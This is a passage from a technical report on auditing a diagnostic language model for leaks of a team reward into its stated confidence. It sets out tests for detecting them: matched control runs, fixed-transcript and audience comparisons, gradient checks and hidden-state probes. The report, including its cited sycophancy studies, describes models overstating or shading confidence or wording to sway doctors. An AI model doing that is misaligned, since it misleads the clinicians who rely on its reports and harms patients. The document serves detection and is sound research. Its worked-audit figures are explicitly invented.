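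Hébert-Johnson and colleagues discuss the same ambiguity. When an auditor finds a group that did better than predicted, the algorithm may have missed a group it could have identified, or the group may have been lucky. They therefore expect calibration only on groups that an algorithm could have identified efficiently from the available data. For the X-ray model, this means developers should base the benefit estimates on information the model receives. This still leaves cases where the information is in the image but the model never learned to use it.

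Experts often have information that the algorithm lacks. Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, study how people distinguish cases that look identical to an algorithm, and find that human judgement can improve predictions on specific cases even when the algorithm is better on average. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (2023) provides a test for such information and applies it to emergency physicians and a risk score for gastrointestinal bleeding. The card-guessing game of Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used a calibrated AI that had not been trained on a team reward, and its confidence figures hid errors by design. Each figure covered two kinds of card pile, one with more red cards than the figure implied and one with fewer.

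A failed test is therefore a reason to investigate, and comparing the model with one trained without the team reward can help identify the cause.

The test also depends on a model of human behaviour, and a simple model can wrongly predict whether a change in stated confidence will help or hurt the team. In the first city-photograph experiment described earlier, from *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024), the AI was about five points more accurate than people alone. Raising its average stated confidence from 70% to 80% increased people's adoption of its advice from 57% to 70%. Multiplying the AI's accuracy advantage by the increase in adoption gives a predicted rise in team accuracy of 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.6 percentage points. Instead, the gain from using the AI fell from 11.9 points to 7.2. Separate estimates for each kind of photograph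 might have revealed the drop, but they would have required more data.

Random mistakes in the benefit estimates make the test less sensitive without creating false alarms. If the estimated benefit has the wrong sign in a fifth of cases, regardless of their residuals, the measured relationship shrinks to 60% of its true size. Detecting it then takes about 2.8 times as many labels.

### Confidence in the wording

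A model can report an accurate 0.70 and still write "a clear case of pneumonia" beside it. A doctor who relies more on the sentence than the number will be overconfident in the diagnosis. This can distort her decision in the same way as leakage, which strictly concerns only the stated number. If developers protect the number well but let the team reward train the prose, the reward may distort the wording instead.

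To test for it, evaluators can remove the number and the explicit advice to accept or check, then ask readers how likely the diagnosis seems from the remaining text. They remove the advice because the team reward is supposed to influence it. The targeted test then works as before, with y − u as the residual, where u is the readers' average answer.

People attach different probabilities to words such as "likely", so u may be badly calibrated even if the team reward has had no effect. A more useful check is whether u − c, the gap between the wording and the number, is larger where the benefit is positive. If bedside images reported at 0.7 come with more confident wording than clinic images reported at 0.7, readers' general habits can't explain the difference. The check doesn't require knowing whether the diagnoses were right. If the gap has a standard deviation of 0.15 from case to case, about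 140 cases of each kind are enough to detect a difference of 0.05. A difference could still have causes other than the reward, since bedside images may need different vocabulary.

Evidence from Fedorova and colleagues suggests that a model's confidence figures can differ considerably from the confidence its words express. They had a language model answer set questions about each piece of reasoning, including whether it expressed uncertainty. In six subjects, they took answers with initial confidence between 90% and 100% and corrected the figures for average accuracy. The corrected figures were too high where the reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low where it didn't. In one case, a model seriously considered two answers, chose the wrong one, and still had a confidence figure of 79.0% after calibration by topic. But they studied reasoning that users may never see and that no team reward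 had shaped.

Developers could also use a language model as the reader, like the listener in LACIE. They would need to compare its judgements with real doctors' on a sample of cases, because a phrase that reassures a doctor may not affect another model. They should also keep the readers' scores out of training. Otherwise the adviser could learn wording that the test reader rates as neutral but that still persuades doctors.

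## Comparison runs and internal checks that locate a leak

To find out whether a failed residual test reflects a leak or just missing information, developers can train the same model again without the team reward. If this control makes the same errors on bedside and clinic images, the team reward didn't cause them.

### Training matched models

The main experiment trains several copies of the model that differ only in w, the weight of the team reward. Suppose the hospital's developers use weights of 0, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5. With a combined reward and a marginal team benefit of 0.4, the formula c = p + wV′(c)/2 predicts overstatements of 0, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.10. If separate training works as intended, the reports will be the same at every weight. Testing several weights takes more training runs than testing two, but a shift that grows steadily with the weight is hard to dismiss as a chance difference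 between runs.

All the copies need the same starting checkpoint. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five methods of training confidence, with and without a preliminary round of fine-tuning for calibration. On one set of mathematics problems, the preliminary round lowered DCPO's ECE from 0.291 to 0.088. An effect that large from the starting checkpoint would hide any plausible leak.

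The control must also keep the correctness training, because that training alone can raise a model's confidence, as Ma and colleagues found for token-based confidence. Other kinds of training have similar effects. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues studied six open models and found that ECE was 0.13 higher on average after instruction tuning, which teaches a model to follow requests. Developers who compared a team-trained model with an untrained one would attribute all of these effects to the team reward.

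When the correctness and team rewards are added together, GRPO's division by the standard deviation can make the runs differ in their correctness training too. Suppose the two rewards are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 0.5 within a group. Adding the team reward at a weight of 1 raises the total standard deviation to 0.71, which shrinks the correctness part of every advantage by 29%. Developers can avoid this by calculating the two advantages separately or leaving out the division.

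The nearest published comparison lacks a matched control. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) evaluated three versions of Qwen3-8B: the original, one fine-tuned on correct answers to trivia questions, and one trained with GRPO to agree with planted wrong answers and to sound certain. Their ECEs on 1,000 multiple-choice questions were 0.097, 0.099 and 0.103, and the difference between the two trained versions was well within chance (p = 0.41). Even a clear difference would have been hard to interpret, because those two versions also differed in training algorithm and number of epochs. The study also measured confidence as the probability of the chosen option, so its results don't cover stated confidence.

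Sahoo suggests that the effect was small partly because the model resisted the reward. Before training, it corrected the planted answer in two of three sampled prompts. The hospital's developers should therefore confirm that the team reward changed the guidance and improved the doctors' results. If it did neither, finding no change in stated confidence is weak evidence that the separation works.

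Sahoo also calls for several random seeds, since two runs with identical settings can end up with different confidence. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) reports the difference in stated confidence between two matched Llama models for three seeds, which was 2.44, 2.28 and 2.45 points on a scale from 1 to 9. The standard deviation of these differences is about 0.1 points, or 0.012 of the scale's range. If the hospital's runs varied as much, three pairs would give a 95% interval of ±0.030 around the average shift, too wide to establish a shift of 0.02. Five pairs would give ±0.015. The same comparison showed a difference of only about 1.4 points for a Qwen and a Gemma model, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

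Matched runs can only reveal leaks that the experiment allows to happen. If every run trains on the same labelled cases, a leak through the labels can't appear. Testing for one requires collecting each run's labels from doctors who use that run's model. Similarly, developers who plan to choose a checkpoint by the team's result should choose it that way in every run.

### Comparing reports on the same transcripts

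A team-trained model may give different diagnoses from the control, and its average confidence could change for that reason alone. In the fixed-transcript test, developers remove this difference by giving both models the same X-rays and written diagnoses and asking each model how likely each diagnosis is to be right. They then compare the two figures for each transcript, which they can do without knowing whether the diagnoses were correct.

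The test needs few cases because most of the variation between images affects both models equally. If the paired differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, detecting an average shift of 0.02 at 5% significance with 80% power takes

n = ((1.96 + 0.84) × 0.05/0.02)² = 49

transcripts, compared with about 4,100 labelled cases for a test against outcomes. More transcripts can't replace more seeds, though. Fifty transcripts can show that two particular models report differently, but only repeated runs can show that the team reward is the reason.

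The figure of 0.05 depends on how much a model's confidence varies when it is asked the same question again. In *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026), the average standard deviation of repeated ratings ranged from 0.021 to 0.127 across combinations of model and question set. If both of the hospital's models varied independently by 0.127, the paired differences would have a standard deviation of at least 0.18, and the test would need about 630 transcripts. Averaging ten ratings per transcript would cut the number of transcripts needed to about 63. Developers with access to the token probabilities can avoid the sampling noise by calculating the average report directly.

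Small differences in procedure can easily have a larger effect than the 0.02 leak in this example, so both models must receive exactly the same prompt. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) calls its results robust because rewording the confidence question moved four of five models by less than 0.10, but a shift of 0.09 would be more than four times the leak. The prompt must also present the diagnosis in the same role, because models are more confident in answers shown as their own. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that this effect ranged from 0.015 to 0.354 across six models when they asked for percentages, so training may change it too. Diagnoses written by the shared starting model are a fair choice because neither trained model wrote them.

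Developers should ask for confidence only after the model's diagnosis is final. *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?* found that asking for an answer and a confidence score together made models easier to talk out of their answers in 12 of 18 combinations of model and dataset. Developers should also check for missing confidence reports. On one set of factual questions, Xi and colleagues obtained no stated confidence for 28% of the Qwen model's responses. If the team-trained model omits its confidence mostly on hard images, the average of the remaining reports will rise even if no individual report has changed.

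To see whether the text matters, developers can also swap the transcripts. Suppose the average reports are:

| | Control's report | Team-trained model's report |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts written by the control | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Transcripts written by the team-trained model | 0.73 | 0.78 |

When each model judges its own work, confidence rises from 0.70 to 0.78. Of this rise, 0.05 comes from a change in how the model reports confidence and 0.03 from a change in what it reads. The 0.03 might come from better diagnoses or more persuasive wording. Pairing the same diagnosis with each model's explanation would separate the two.

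A difference on fixed transcripts proves that the team reward influenced the reports if nothing else differed between the runs and the difference recurs across seeds. It doesn't show which model is better calibrated, because that requires comparing the reports with outcomes. If the control reports 0.80, the team-trained model reports 0.75 and the diagnoses are right 70% of the time, the leak has made the report more accurate. It's still a leak, and with different doctors it might raise the reported confidence instead of lowering it.

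Shifts on different kinds of image can cancel out, so developers should also check whether the paired differences vary with the marginal team benefit, as in the targeted residual test. In this comparison, missing information can't be mistaken for a leak if the control lacks it too.

### Changing the audience

The fixed-transcript test compares two models, whereas the audience test uses one model and one diagnosis and changes only the prompt's description of who will read the report. For example, the report might be going to an archive, to a junior doctor who will act on it, or to a senior doctor who will act on it. The diagnosis is equally likely to be right in each case, so the stated confidence should stay the same, though the guidance may change.

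The diagnosis must stay fixed because changing the audience can change the answer. In *Who's Asking?* (2025), accuracy on two question sets fell when the prompt described the person asking as sceptical, credulous or adversarial. In *PARROT* (2025), which tests how models respond to people who insist on wrong answers, GPT-4's confidence in the asserted answer rose by 0.69 while its confidence in the correct one fell by 0.51. When a model switches its answer under pressure and then reports high confidence, both the answer and the stated confidence have changed.

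Any added text can raise confidence, even if it says nothing about an audience. Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, asked a Qwen model to rate unfinished solutions to mathematics problems. With no added text, 62.0% of the solutions received the highest rating. The share was 68.0% with 128 tokens of Shakespeare before the problem and 90.4% with about 16,000 tokens. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, found that criticism, approval and irrelevant remarks all raised stated confidence. The sentence about the junior doctor therefore needs a neutral counterpart of the same length, such as a remark about the image's file format.

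Several studies offer ways to word the prompts. *It's Not Always Sycophancy* (2026) kept a question and a suggested wrong answer fixed while presenting the suggestion neutrally, as the user's opinion or as the view of an expert such as an attending physician. *BASIL* (2025) compared prompts with no opinion, a third party's opinion and the user's own. It measured separately how far the model's stated probability moved and whether the movement made the probability less rational. The audience test needs the same distinction, but it should leave out opinions about the answer, because a senior doctor's view is evidence about the diagnosis and an accurate model may reasonably respond to it. The prompt should also say that the hospital assigns doctors at random. Otherwise, mentioning a senior doctor might suggest a difficult case.

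Developers can vary the stakes in a similar way. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) used a prompt that gives 1 point for a correct answer, −λ for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining, and changed only λ. With confidence c, answering is worthwhile when c − λ(1 − c) > 0, or c > λ/(1 + λ). A model with a confidence of 0.70 should answer when λ is 1, abstain when λ is 4, and report 0.70 both times.

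Incentives in the prompt may affect how cautious a model sounds. In *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025), one of OpenAI's open models hedged in 3 or 4 of 24 runs when the prompt praised caution and in 1 of 24 when it praised competence. These numbers are too small to establish much, and the model wrote new answers each time. *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (2025) found that models' confidence varied with the level of expertise they were told to adopt, although their accuracy hardly changed. The hospital's prompt should therefore describe the reader without giving the model a new role.

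None of these studies trained a model on a team reward, yet they found many shifts of the kind the audience test is meant to detect. A shift in the team-trained model is therefore weak evidence of a leak unless it is larger than the control's, and the difference between the two shifts measures the extra effect. If mentioning a junior doctor raises the control's report from 0.70 to 0.72 and the team-trained model's from 0.71 to 0.79, the extra effect is 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.06.

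The direction of this extra effect helps identify the cause. Suppose a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right. Team pressure would raise the reported confidence for a junior doctor who is right 60% of the time and lower it for a senior doctor who is right 80% of the time. If the confidence head was instead trained on whether the final decision was right, it would report higher confidence for the senior doctor, because her final decisions are better.

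Passing the audience test doesn't rule out a leak. If the training episodes didn't include the reader's identity, the model had no way to learn to give different reports to different doctors, so it could overstate its confidence to all of them equally and still pass.

### Checks inside the network

Developers who control the training code can look for some leaks directly. The simplest check is to compute the gradient on the confidence head twice for one saved batch of episodes, once with the real team rewards and once with altered ones, keeping everything else fixed, including the labels and random seeds. If the separation works, the two gradients are identical. A difference reveals a combined reward, a misplaced mask or a missing stop-gradient.

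The test must alter the team rewards in a way that changes the advantages. If GRPO calculates a separate advantage for the team reward, multiplying every team reward by 100 has no effect, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it, and code with a misplaced mask would pass. Reversing the sign of the rewards avoids this problem.

Comparing the weights after the update can also reveal a leak, because the optimizer can let the team reward affect confidence training even when the two gradients are separate. Many training programs limit the overall length of the gradient. Suppose the limit is 1, the confidence gradient has a length of 0.3, and the team gradient, which acts on other weights, has a length of 4. Their combined length is about 4.01, so the program divides both by that number. This shrinks the confidence gradient to about a quarter of its size, which slows the confidence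 training without changing its direction. Limiting each gradient's length separately prevents this.

When one language model writes both the confidence report and the guidance, no weights are used only for the report, so the check can only confirm that the team reward gives no credit to the confidence tokens. Masking those tokens from the team reward passes the check even if the reward still changes the report through the shared weights. Developers therefore also need to log s, the inner product of the report's gradient and the team reward's gradient on the backbone. Ma and colleagues analysed a different inner product, between the gradients for accuracy and calibration.

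Developers should log s on a fixed set of transcripts, separately for cases with positive and negative team benefit. Values that vary around zero cause little lasting drift, but team pressure would keep s positive on bedside images and negative on clinic images. Because optimizers rescale gradients, it is more reliable to apply one update from the team reward alone to a copy of the model and measure how the reports change. With the earlier values, the change is only 0.002 per step, so developers have to calculate it from token probabilities, because a figure rounded to the nearest 0.1 would almost never change.

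The remaining check compares stated confidence with a new linear predictor of correctness fitted to the backbone's hidden states. Developers run the same labelled transcripts through the control and the team-trained model, then fit one predictor to each model's hidden states. Xi and colleagues fitted theirs on 10,000 questions and chose the layer using separate validation data. The best layers were about 60–65% of the way through the network. Team training may move the signal to a different layer, so developers should choose the layer separately for each model.

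If the predictor works equally well in both models but only the team-trained model's stated confidence departs from its predictions, the backbone still has the information and the stated confidence has changed. Refitting the stated confidence can correct this. If the predictor works less well in the team-trained model, the backbone may have lost information. A poorly fitted predictor, like the classifier that Ma and colleagues used, would perform badly in both models, so it couldn't distinguish between these two cases.

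A gap between the predictor and the stated confidence is not by itself evidence of a leak. Zhang and colleagues found an average correlation of only 0.135 between stated confidence and the probability of the chosen answer across 30 models.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, gives one reason for such gaps. He asked models to answer questions and state their confidence. Later, he asked whether they would show each answer to a user or say "I don't know". He hadn't mentioned this choice when he asked for their confidence. In four models that answered without reasoning first, confidence on a verbal scale still predicted the choice better than it predicted correctness, with an AUROC 0.05 to 0.26 higher in all eight combinations of model and question set. In two Gemma models, the hidden state after the answer also encoded the later choice more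 strongly than correctness.

The study involved no team reward, but its findings resemble the effect of a leak, in which stated confidence follows what the model will do with an answer more than whether the answer is right. Only a larger gap in the team-trained model than in the control would suggest that the team reward contributed.

### Matching leaks to patterns

The table gives the expected results for each cause. The last row describes a model with no leak.

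| Cause | Reports on the same transcripts, compared with the control | Audience test, compared with the control | Gradient checks | Fresh predictor on hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Combined reward, or a missing mask or stop-gradient | Move in the direction that helps the team, further at higher weights | May show higher reports for weaker doctors | Altering the team reward changes the confidence gradient | Accurate, but stated confidence departs from it |
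| Drift through shared weights | Move with the weight of the team reward, often in the direction that helps the team | Usually no extra effect | No credit reaches the confidence tokens, but s keeps the same sign | Accurate, but stated confidence departs from it |
| Information lost from the backbone | Bunch together, perhaps with the same average | Usually no extra effect | No credit reaches the confidence output, and s may average zero | Less accurate than in the control |
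| Text shaped by team training | Stay the same until developers swap the text | No extra effect with the text fixed | Clean | Accurate once fitted to the new text |
| Labels taken from the joint decision | Rise where the team does better than the model | May show higher reports for stronger doctors | Clean | Matches the report if fitted to the same labels, but not if fitted to checked diagnoses |
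| Checkpoint chosen by the team's result | Differ at the chosen checkpoints, but not on average over all of them | Usually no extra effect | Clean | Accurate |
| Correctness training alone | No difference, though both models may be overconfident | No extra effect | Clean | Departs from stated confidence in both models |

Some patterns remain ambiguous. If reported confidence shifts on fixed transcripts even though the confidence gradients are clean, the cause could be shared weights, labels or the choice of checkpoint. On bedside images, team pressure and joint-decision labels may both raise reported confidence. Clinic images help distinguish the two. The doctors there are better than the model, so team pressure lowers its reported confidence, while joint-decision labels raise it.

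A weaker predictor is also ambiguous, because the information may be gone or may have become too faint for a new predictor to learn from the available labels. Fitting the predictor for longer, or on more cases, can show which has happened. Several leaks can also occur together, and if they have opposite effects, a fixed-transcript test may not detect them.

### A worked audit

All the results in this example are invented. The hospital uses a language model that writes a diagnosis, then its confidence, then its guidance. Masks apply the team reward only to the guidance tokens, but the same weights produce all the tokens. Half the images come from the bedside and half come from the clinic. The model fails the targeted residual test, even though its average confidence of 0.72 is close to its accuracy of 0.70.

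The developers train five models at each of three weights, using the same labelled cases and keeping the final checkpoint of every run. They ask all 15 models for their confidence in the same 200 diagnoses, which the starting model wrote. These diagnoses are right 60% of the time on bedside images and 80% on clinic images.

| Invented average report | w = 0 | w = 0.25 | w = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
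| Bedside images | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| Clinic images | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| All images | 0.71 | 0.715 | 0.72 |

At the highest team-reward weight, stated confidence is 0.06 higher than the control's on bedside images and 0.04 lower on clinic images, with a 95% interval of ±0.015 for each. Both shifts grow with the weight, so the team reward influences stated confidence. The overall average moves by only 0.01, which explains why nobody noticed. The control's calibration errors are 0.04 on bedside images and 0.02 on clinic images, compared with 0.10 and 0.06 at the highest weight.

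The developers next look for the cause of the differences between runs. Every run used the same labels and kept its final checkpoint, so neither the labels nor checkpoint selection can explain them. Swapping the models' explanations while keeping the diagnoses fixed changes reported confidence by less than 0.01, so the explanation text is an unlikely cause. Mentioning a junior doctor raises confidence by 0.02 in both the control and the team-trained models, but this is weak evidence because the training episodes never identified the reader.

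Reversing the sign of the team rewards leaves the credit for the confidence tokens unchanged, so the masks work. But s is positive on bedside images and negative on clinic images through most of training. Summed over all steps at the highest weight, the team updates alone would have moved the reports by about +0.09 on bedside images and −0.06 on clinic images. The observed shifts are two-thirds as large, which is plausible because the Brier score kept pulling the reports back.

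Finally, the developers fit new predictors to the hidden states. The predictors' AUROC is 0.81 in the control and 0.80 in the team-trained models, and in both, their predictions average close to 0.60 for bedside images and 0.80 for clinic images. The hidden states therefore still contain the information needed for these predictions after team training.

The developers conclude that the confidence reports drifted because training the guidance changed weights that both tasks share. They return to the control, freeze its weights and train the guidance in a separate adapter, which they switch off when the model reports its confidence. On fixed transcripts, the reports should match the control's exactly. Any remaining difference would point to a fault in the separation, such as a confidence run that reuses stored results from the guidance run.
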